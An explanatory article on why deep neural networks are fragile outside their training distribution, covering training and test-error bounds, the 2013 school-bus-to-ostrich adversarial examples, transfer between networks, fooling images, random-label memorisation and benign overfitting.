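# Why deep neural networks are fragile outside their training distribution

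## What does training estimate, and what does a good test score promise?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers, which a computer sets by working through examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and generate text. Their builders judge them mainly by accuracy on examples kept back from training, and many score very well. But they can fail when their inputs differ from the training examples, even in ways that would not trouble a person. In the best-known case, from 2013, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for anyone to see, and a network classified it as an ostrich. Ordinary differences, such as those between one round of collecting photographs and the next, also reduce accuracy.

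A common explanation for why deep neural networks are fragile outside their training distribution is that training overfits their parameters, because there are too many of them for the number of examples.

### How training sets the parameters

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it is a vector (an ordered list) of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, the size that lecture slides from Georgia Tech use as their example. A classifier is a function that takes such a vector $x$ and returns a probability for each class, say cat, dog and ship. The adjustable values inside the function are its parameters, or weights, written together as $\theta$. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get one score per class. A deep network puts many layers of weighted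 sums between the pixels and the scores, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. In both cases a last step, the softmax, turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_\theta(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Training starts from $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and looks for parameters that make the average cross-entropy loss small:

$$\hat L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

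Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The term is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the derivation. For independent examples, the probability of all the observed labels is the product of the individual probabilities $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing which parameters maximise it. Dividing by $n$ and changing the sign gives the loss above, which the same parameters minimise.

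A trained network is a parameter estimate in much the same sense as a fitted line, but its parameters have no true values to approach. Classical statistics commonly posits a specific model of the process that generates the data and estimates that model's parameters. Deep networks, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning*, are rich but generic, and practitioners typically choose them without reference to any such process. For example, nobody supposes that a network with some correct set of weights generated photographs of cats.

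Training approximates a function from inputs to class probabilities. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is smallest when $p_\theta(k \mid x)$ equals the actual share of class $k$ among examples with input $x$, but this holds only for inputs that the data source produces. An input that never occurs adds nothing to the average loss, so two networks can have exactly the same loss and give opposite answers on that input.

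The search for good parameters proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla \hat L(\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss rises when that parameter increases. One step moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \hat L(\theta)$$

For a softmax classifier that works directly on the pixels, the gradient is what *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarises as "prediction minus label", multiplied by the input. The label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

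In a toy example, each image has three grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the training set contains a "cat" (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a "dog" (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). With all weights at zero, both classes get probability 0.5 on both images, and the average loss is 0.69. For the cat weights, the cat image contributes (0.5 − 1) × (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to the gradient and the dog image contributes (0.5 − 0) × (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). These average to (0.175, 0, −0.175). A step with $\eta = 1$ subtracts this average, so the cat weights become (−0.175, 0, 0.175) and the dog weights become the opposite. The correct label now gets probability 0.56 on each image, and the average loss falls to 0.58.

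Training a real network takes many thousands of such steps, each usually using a small random batch of examples. Back-propagation computes the slopes for the inner layers by applying the chain rule of calculus in an organised way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Neural Networks* (2022) works through the calculation weight by weight.

After its single step, the toy classifier outputs "cat" whenever the third pixel is brighter than the first. The images in which those two pixels are equally bright make up its decision boundary, the surface in input space where the output changes. This boundary is a flat plane, but a deep network's boundary can curve through a space of thousands of dimensions.

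### From a test score to future accuracy

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will do well on new images, since a lookup table of the training set would achieve it too. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe a network with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on 50,000 images, that classified every training image and about 89 percent of the test images correctly. Practitioners therefore set some examples aside before training and measure the error on those.

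To estimate the error on future inputs from the error on this test set, we must assume that the training, test and future examples all come independently from one fixed probability distribution $P$ over images and their labels. This is the "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption, and $P$ is called the training distribution. The expected error $R(f)$ of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it misclassifies a random example from $P$, and the test error $\hat R(f)$ is the share it misclassifies among $m$ test examples. Neither the test examples nor the future ones influenced the classifier, so they are statistically interchangeable. The test error is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the expected error, as Seldin (2025) explains in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

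Hardt and Recht also show how far off it can be. For a classifier chosen independently of the test examples, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.012. A classifier that gets 5 percent of the test images wrong therefore has, with 95 percent confidence, an expected error below 6.2 percent. If it makes no mistakes on the test set, the square root can be replaced with $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, which lowers the bound to 0.03 percent. Neither formula depends on the number of parameters, so a fresh test set gives the same guarantee for a network with a million weights as for a straight line.

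Test data are fresh only until they are used to choose a method. If a developer gets a disappointing test result, tries another method, and keeps whichever did better on the test set, the test error of the chosen method is no longer an unbiased estimate of its expected error. Seldin stresses that calling the data a test set does not change this.

The guarantee from a clean test covers only average performance over $P$, so the network may still be wrong on any single image. The score also reveals little about rare cases. If one kind of image makes up one in 100,000 of the distribution, a random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. A network could get every such image wrong, and its score would usually be unaffected.

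A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a network receives in use come from a distribution $Q$ that differs from its training distribution $P$. A score measured on $P$ puts no limit on the error under $Q$ unless we know how the two are related. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* says that without the i.i.d. assumption "we would be dead in the water". Seldin gives spam filtering as an example of a task where the assumption fails, because spammers deliberately change their messages to get past the filter.

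It is hard to establish how often the assumption holds elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that nobody can test it directly and that it serves as a guideline for collecting data. They discuss a check on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the main benchmark for image classifiers. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, following the original collection method, and found that existing models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, although the models kept their ranking. Recht's group attributed the drop to subtle shifts in how they had collected the data. The years researchers had spent tuning their methods to the old test set seemed a less likely cause, because newer and more accurate models lost less accuracy, which over-tuning would not predict. If the group is right, they tried to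 reproduce a distribution and missed it by enough to lower the models' accuracy.

### Overfitting is not the same as distribution shift

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training sample and therefore performs worse on new data from the same distribution. A small example shows how this differs from failure under distribution shift.

A tank fills with water at one centimetre a minute. After four minutes the water reaches an overflow pipe, and the depth stays at 4 cm. Someone reads a poor gauge at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes and writes down 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5 cm. Every reading is off by half a centimetre, alternately too high and too low. The straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors is $x + 0.1$, where $x$ is the time in minutes. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, enough to pass through all five readings exactly:

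$$p(x) = x + \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{4}{3}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(x-2)^4$$

| Minutes | True depth (cm) | Line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.69 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.69 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.69 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.1 | 70.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8.1 | 392.5 |

The polynomial fits all five readings exactly, while the line misses each by 0.4 or 0.6 cm. Between the readings, though, the line is within 0.1 cm of the true depth, while the polynomial is off by 0.5 cm on average and gives a negative depth at half a minute. The polynomial is overfitting, because its bends follow the gauge's errors. A few new readings from the first four minutes would reveal the overfitting, and fitting the polynomial to many more would largely eliminate it.

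Both curves fail after minute four. The polynomial's answers are absurd, but the line's failure is more instructive because the line has not overfitted. It stays close to the truth over the whole range of the data and would score well on any test set from the first four minutes. Yet at eight minutes it is wrong by a factor of two, because the overflow pipe did not affect any of the readings. A reading from minute six or knowledge of the pipe would help, but more data from the same four minutes would not.

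Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University illustrate the general point with a fitted slope, which summarizes the training data without any assumptions but can be wrong when someone uses it to draw conclusions about anything else.

The polynomial is an imperfect stand-in for a network. Large networks can fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict fresh data well, and their test error can even fall again as they grow past the point of perfect fit, a pattern called double descent. Bartlett and colleagues call a close fit that does no harm "benign overfitting", but the definition used here counts a fit as overfitting only if it harms predictions on fresh data. A network that scores well on a fresh test set has not overfit in this sense, so its failures elsewhere need another explanation, or at least a further argument.

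### Measuring the size of a change

The ostrich result concerns small changes to an image, so we need a way to measure them. A norm measures the size of $\delta$, the list of pixel-by-pixel differences between the altered image and the original. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

The three-pixel cat from earlier is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the decision boundary is where the first and third pixels are equally bright. Darkening the third pixel by 0.7 reaches the boundary, and this change measures 0.7 in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. Brightening the first pixel by 0.35 and darkening the third by 0.35 also reaches it, at (0.55, 0.5, 0.55), but with an L-infinity norm of only 0.35 and an L2 norm of about 0.49.

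A perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the attacker can reach the boundary by changing both pixels, but with an L2 budget of 0.4, no allowed change reaches it. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore means little without the norm. An L-infinity budget allows every image inside a cube of side $2\varepsilon$ around the original, and an L2 budget allows every image inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A test score is an average over sampled images, whereas an attacker searches the cube or ball for the worst image.

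Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a sharply detailed photograph one pixel to the left can change many pixel values a great deal, so the change is large in both norms, yet hardly anyone would see it. A network could withstand every change within a small budget and still fail on the shifted picture. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly notes that a guarantee may hold only under a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) that natural distribution shift need not satisfy.

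## What happened in the school bus and ostrich experiment?

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, discovered in 2011 that he could make an image classifier fail by changing its input almost invisibly. He told Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, that he was "too lazy" to publish the images for almost two years. Wojciech Zaremba eventually suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Some of the other contributors dropped out, leaving a paper mostly about Szegedy's images. The paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, appeared online on 21 December 2013.

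Attacks on classifiers began before this paper. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow (2017), one of the paper's seven authors, presented a timeline that starts with a 2004 attack on spam filters. According to the timeline, Battista Biggio's group fooled neural networks in 2013, and Szegedy's group fooled ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly later that year. ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made the Szegedy paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on such attacks and on defences against them.

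Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the paper. The term usually means an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a network gets it wrong while a person would not. Goodfellow now prefers to count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. His example is an apple he photographed in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The contrast with people is not absolute, because in an experiment that Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) ran with colleagues, images that fooled many vision models also influenced people who had only a limited time to look.

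### The search for the smallest change

Where training adjusts the weights, the attack holds them fixed and adjusts the image. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, which the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and choose any wrong label $\ell$ as the target. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $\delta$, in the L2 norm, that produces the target label:

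$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=\ell \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel in its permitted range, so the result is still an image. The problem sets no limit on the size of the change, because the search has to find that size.

It is hard to solve directly. A label either changes or stays the same, which gives no clue about which way to move the pixels. The researchers therefore replaced the requirement on the label with a continuous loss, such as the cross-entropy, which falls as the network's probability for $\ell$ rises:

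$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,|\delta| + \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\ \ell) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

Back-propagation computes the slope of this loss with respect to each pixel, just as it does for each weight during training. An optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS then uses these slopes to minimise the loss while keeping the pixels in range. It estimates the loss's curvature from recent gradients, which usually lets it converge in fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

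The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between a small change and a high probability for the target label. The paper describes a search for the smallest $c$ that works, but this cannot be right as printed, because a smaller $c$ penalizes size less and makes the change larger. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) put the constant on the loss instead, so the smallest constant $C$ that still produces the target label gives the smallest change. They start from a tiny $C$ and double it until the attack succeeds. Then they repeatedly halve the gap between the largest value known to fail and the smallest known to succeed.

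We can run this search on the three-pixel classifier from earlier, using its weights after one training step. The cat is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the target is "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, the search minimises the squared length of the change plus $C$ times the cross-entropy loss. With $C = 2$, the minimum is at about (0.39, 0.5, 0.71), which the classifier still labels a cat. With $C = 8$, it is at about (0.83, 0.5, 0.27), which the classifier labels a dog, but this is 0.89 away from the original. Repeatedly halving the gap between these two values brings $C$ towards 4, where the minimum reaches the decision boundary at (0.55, 0.5, 0.55), 0.49 away from the original.

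The answer is exact for this classifier. But the loss of a deep network has many local minima, and the optimiser may stop at one that is not the lowest. An even closer image with the target label may therefore exist, so the distortions in the paper are upper limits on the smallest change needed.

### From bus to ostrich

The network in the famous pictures was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The researchers took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and ran the search on each, with "ostrich" as the target. Their figure shows the original on the left, the altered image on the right and the difference between them in the middle, magnified ten times to make it visible. AlexNet classified every altered image in the figure as "ostrich, Struthio camelus".

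The figure includes the bus, although its caption names only the ostrich. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* reprints the picture, credits it to Szegedy and identifies the vehicle as a school bus. It also shows a building that was misclassified as an ostrich, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reprints an example with a dog. The researchers chose the ostrich label, and their method can target any other label. AlexNet had no particular tendency to confuse buses with ostriches.

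To compare images of different sizes, they measured distortion as a root mean square, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i^2}$$

The average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the distortion is about 1.7 levels. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of this size to a colour image 224 pixels square has an L2 norm of about 2.5, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 388. Individual pixels may have changed by more than the average.

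The researchers chose the pictured examples at random, so the bus was not an exceptional case. They also attacked networks that recognize handwritten digits and a car detector built on a very large network trained on YouTube images. For all of these networks, the search found an adversarial example close to every image they tried.

### Handwritten digits and random noise

Most of the paper's measurements come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. The researchers trained several small classifiers on it and recorded how much distortion it took to bring each one's accuracy to 0 percent. The average distortion was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, 0.065 for one with 200 units in each layer, and 0.062 for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The weakness is therefore not limited to deep networks. Adding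 a heavy penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's average to 0.14, but that version misclassified 20 percent of ordinary test digits.

A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, roughly nine times the distortion in the photographs. The claim that the changes are too small to see therefore holds better for the ImageNet photographs than for the MNIST digits. Tabacof and Valle also found that the distortions were larger and more visible on MNIST when they repeated the attack with their own networks.

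Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white and about sixteen times the adversarial distortion. People could hardly read the resulting digits, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. A set of reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, gives the noise level as 0.1, but this must be a slip, because elsewhere in the paper, noise of 0.1 leaves comparable networks with less than 3 percent error. An adversarial change is effective mainly because of its direction, meaning which pixels go up and which go down, and random noise almost never has a similar direction.

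### Fooling a second network

An adversarial example transfers when it was made to fool one network and also fools another. Any wrong answer counts, so the second network does not have to classify the bus as an ostrich. Goodfellow credits the 2013 paper with the first observation of transfer.

The researchers first altered the MNIST training images to fool one classifier and then tested the others on them. The network with 100-unit layers misclassified 20.3 percent of the images made against the network with 200-unit layers. The 200-unit network misclassified 6.6 percent of the images made against the 100-unit network. Both networks classified all the unaltered training images correctly, so these errors came from the alterations. But some of the high error rates in the paper's table don't show that the alterations transferred between classifiers. The heavily penalised linear classifier misclassified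 21.1 percent of the images made against the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2 percent of the unaltered images.

A harder test included networks that had no training images in common. The researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. Then they altered the test digits to fool A and measured the error of all three networks on the altered digits.

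| Test digits | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transfer weakly to C, which misclassifies 5.9 percent of the altered digits, compared with 2.1 percent of unaltered ones. This is expected because the search stops just beyond A's decision boundary, so if C's boundary lies slightly further out, C still classifies the image correctly. Enlarging the change moves the image further in the same direction and raises C's error to 43 percent, while random noise of the same size results in an error of 2.7 percent. For the other pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, the enlarged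 changes produce between 22 and 50 percent error. A direction that increases one network's error therefore tends to increase the error of another trained on none of the same examples, which is relevant to whether the fragility is a form of overfitting.

Later accounts tend to make the result sound stronger. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* states that the 2013 attack "transfers well between different deep visual classifiers". But the 2013 paper's transfer figures are for small digit classifiers that, unlike AlexNet, have no convolutional layers, and the figures are mostly modest for the smallest changes.

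Better evidence for large networks came later, from a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces. The attackers built images to fool four ImageNet networks at once, then tried them on a fifth. Whichever network they left out, its accuracy on these images was at most 6 percent. The distortion was about 17 levels out of 255, ten times that of the ostrich pictures, and the attackers counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can therefore train substitutes and build images that fool them, and those images will have a good chance of fooling the target too.

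### Rare but close to every image

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could classify new images well when almost every one of them had a misclassified image right beside it. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" in the space of images. These pockets would be extremely improbable, so a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, but also dense, so there would be one near virtually every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which appear in every stretch of the number line even though a number drawn at random from the line has zero probability of being rational.

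The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's scores change continuously with the pixels. If "ostrich" has the highest score for one image, it also has the highest score for all sufficiently similar images, so every pocket has some volume, unlike a single point on a line. To investigate how much, Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images and checked whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. They made 125 such images for each of three classifiers and tested 100 random versions of each image at every noise level. To move all the images out of their pockets, they needed noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had put them there, especially for the ImageNet network.

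So the pockets have some width, which helps explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, because two networks with slightly different boundaries can both be wrong throughout the same region. But the unaltered photographs withstood noise much better than the adversarial ones, so the regions around ordinary images are more stable than the pockets.

The 2013 paper did not establish how often adversarial examples occur or explain why the search always succeeded. It calculated only an upper limit on how much each layer could magnify a small change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, proposed a cause and replaced the slow search with a single gradient step. It also drew the broad conclusion from the 2013 results that classifiers which do very well on test sets are still not learning the concepts that determine the correct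 label.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

Szegedy's group had changed the network's label while keeping the picture nearly the same. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead looked for pictures that mean nothing to a person but that a network assigns to a familiar class with high confidence, measured as the softmax probability of that class. They called these "fooling images".

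An evolutionary algorithm produced the images. It stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round it copies one of these at random, mutates the copy and runs it through the network. The new image replaces the stored one for any class in which it scores higher. In one version every pixel mutates separately, which produces something like television static. In another, a small evolving formula turns each pixel's position into a colour, which produces patterns with symmetry and repetition.

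Fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images that a digit classifier with a 0.94 percent error rate labelled as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence, for every digit. A version of AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59 percent, although 45 classes had an image that it labelled with at least 99 percent confidence. Regular patterns worked far better, reaching a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on natural photographs. Gradient ascent on the pixels, a method closely related to the 2013 attack, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 percent confidence.

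Many of the patterns contain some feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Removing some of a pattern's repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers took this as a sign that the network responds more to parts and textures than to an object's overall structure.

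These images also transfer between networks. Two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64 percent of the images evolved on either one. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was 17 to 21 percent, still far above the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing. Nguyen's group also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. The ImageNet network then had much lower confidence in newly evolved images, with a median of 11.7 percent, but the digit classifier was no harder to fool after fifteen rounds of retraining.

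Psychologists have disputed how meaningless the images are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the patterns to 200 people and asked them which of two labels a machine had given each one. The participants picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement varied widely between people and images, and that it dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and alternative labels. The participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Even the 74 percent is weak evidence that people see a baseball in the pattern, because choosing between two labels is much easier than naming an object unprompted.

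Nguyen's group suspected that classifiers are fooled because they learn the probability of each label given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. The label probabilities add up to 1 even for static, and this network had no class for "none of these". Such images don't affect the training loss, so the region that a network assigns to "baseball" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a baseball. The altered bus lay just across a decision boundary from an ordinary photograph, whereas a fooling image can lie deep inside a class's region and far from every photograph. A model that also estimated the probability of the image could lower its confidence on fooling images, but in 2014 no such model worked well enough on ImageNet for Nguyen's group to test the idea.

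## Is the fragility a form of overfitting?

The earlier network with 1,649,402 parameters learned from 50,000 images, or about 33 parameters per image. Each image sets one condition, that the network label it correctly. With far more parameters than conditions, infinitely many parameter settings satisfy them all, and these settings give different labels to images outside the training set. Training ends at one of these settings, which looks badly determined by the data. The loss forces it to be correct on the training images, but it seems close to arbitrary everywhere else. A change too small to see could then move a photograph off the few points where the network has to be right. This is the strongest form of the overfitting explanation, and it leads to the standard remedies of using fewer parameters, penalizing large weights, or adding more data.

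But people use "overfitting" for three different claims. The first is that a network has overfitted its sample, as the polynomial did with the gauge readings. If so, a network trained on other images would make different mistakes.

A network may also be fitted too closely to its training distribution. It then relies on whatever predicts the label there, and nothing constrains its answers on inputs that the distribution almost never produces. A fresh test set from the same distribution cannot reveal the problem, which is not overfitting under the definition used so far, although people often call it that.

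Finally, researchers may have overfitted to a benchmark by spending years keeping whichever methods scored best on one public test set. The rebuilt ImageNet test is evidence against this being the main reason for lost accuracy. Benchmark overfitting also can't explain the 2013 attack. It inflates a score, but the attack succeeded on inputs very close to images that the networks classified correctly, including training images.

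### Small models and separate samples

In his reading-group slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi observed that the 2013 networks "aren't over-fitting in any obvious sense", because they did well on new examples from the same source. Two of them, digit classifiers with two hidden layers, made no errors on their training images and misclassified only 1.64 and 1.54 percent of the test images.

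The linear classifiers are stronger evidence because they had little room to overfit, with about 7,850 parameters each for 60,000 training digits. Szegedy and colleagues trained one with a light penalty on large weights, and it misclassified 6.7 percent of the training digits and 7.4 percent of the test digits. Another, with a medium penalty, misclassified 10 percent of the training digits and 9.4 percent of the test digits, so it did slightly better on the test digits. Small changes to the digits still reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to zero. The medium penalty raised the distortion needed from 0.062 to 0.1, so this standard remedy for overfitting made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

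Adversarial digits made for one network often fooled another network trained on none of the same images. Quirks of a single training sample also cannot explain this. The smallest changes transferred only weakly, though, so the exact position of the nearest misclassified input depends on the sample or the training run.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. The labels then had no relation to the images, so a network could reach a low training error only by memorising 50,000 arbitrary answers. They kept the training settings they had used for the real labels. The results below are for networks trained without data augmentation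 (extra training images made by cropping or recolouring) or a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
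| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the correct labels. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of about a million ImageNet labels assigned at random from 1,000 classes. Networks could even memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

Memorising a training set takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang's group proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ parameters can give any labels to any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ values each. The construction uses $d$ parameters to project the inputs onto a line at distinct positions, then places one hidden unit's threshold just before each position. The first unit responds to all the inputs, the next to all but one, and so on, so we can set the $n$ output weights one at a time to produce any labels. For the CIFAR-10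 training set, that makes 103,072 parameters.

These networks can therefore fit anything, as the overfitting explanation requires, but its conclusion does not follow. With real labels, the same network with the same training settings classified 86 percent of new images correctly. Regularisation, the general name for techniques that limit how closely a model fits its training data, cannot account for the difference, because data augmentation and a weight penalty together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. In the same experiment, severe overfitting to a sample reduced test accuracy to chance.

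### Fitting noise without harm

Textbooks traditionally describe test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model gains enough parameters to capture real patterns, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data perfectly. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a shape known as double descent.

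At the threshold, barely one setting of the parameters fits the training data, so the model has to fit every error in the labels. The polynomial through the five gauge readings was at this threshold. Beyond it, many settings fit, and training tends to find one with small weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that theorists can derive the curve rigorously for linear regression and some related models, but that deep networks are harder to analyse. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that the peak grows with label noise and does not always appear.

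A small example shows how fitting noise can be harmless. A linear model learns to predict a number from 100 training examples. Each input has one strong feature with a typical size of 1, and 10,000 faint features that are each randomly +0.01 or −0.01. The correct answer equals the strong feature, but every training label is off by random noise with a typical size of 1. Many sets of weights reproduce these noisy labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest Euclidean length. In this set, the weight on the strong feature is close to 1, and the weights on the faint features fit the noise. They can do this because each training example's faint features form a random pattern of signs, and the weights tie that example's noise to its pattern. A new input's pattern is almost unrelated to the 100 training patterns, so the memorised noise nearly cancels. The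 typical error on new inputs is about 0.14, roughly one-seventh the size of the memorised noise.

This is a case of benign overfitting. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that neither benign overfitting nor double descent requires a new theory. He traces double descent to at least 1989 and reproduces benign overfitting with a degree-150 polynomial, penalizing higher powers more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise.

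Wilson's formal argument uses a bound much older than deep learning. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with training error in place of test error and the added term $\ln(1/\pi(h))$. If we give more weight to functions with short descriptions, this term is roughly $0.69\,C$ for a network that compresses to $C$ bits. If a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 2,000 bits, its expected error is at most 12 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes must hold at least 166,000 bits, so its bound exceeds 100 percent. The bound therefore separates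 the two cases in the random-label experiment, which a parameter count cannot do. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 percent.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) question whether simplicity explains these results. They point out that a description's length depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single model to good predictions. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complex functions. Why compressible functions suit real photographs so well remains unexplained. The dispute matters little for fragility, because both sides are discussing average error on the training distribution.

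### Memorised noise under attack

In the example with 10,000 faint features, each faint weight is about 0.1, but the vector of these weights has an L2 norm of 10. An attacker can shift every faint feature by about 0.001, a tenth of its size, in the direction that raises the prediction. The total change has an L2 norm of 0.1 but raises the prediction by 1, seven times the model's ordinary error. The correct answer hardly changes, because it depends only on the strong feature.

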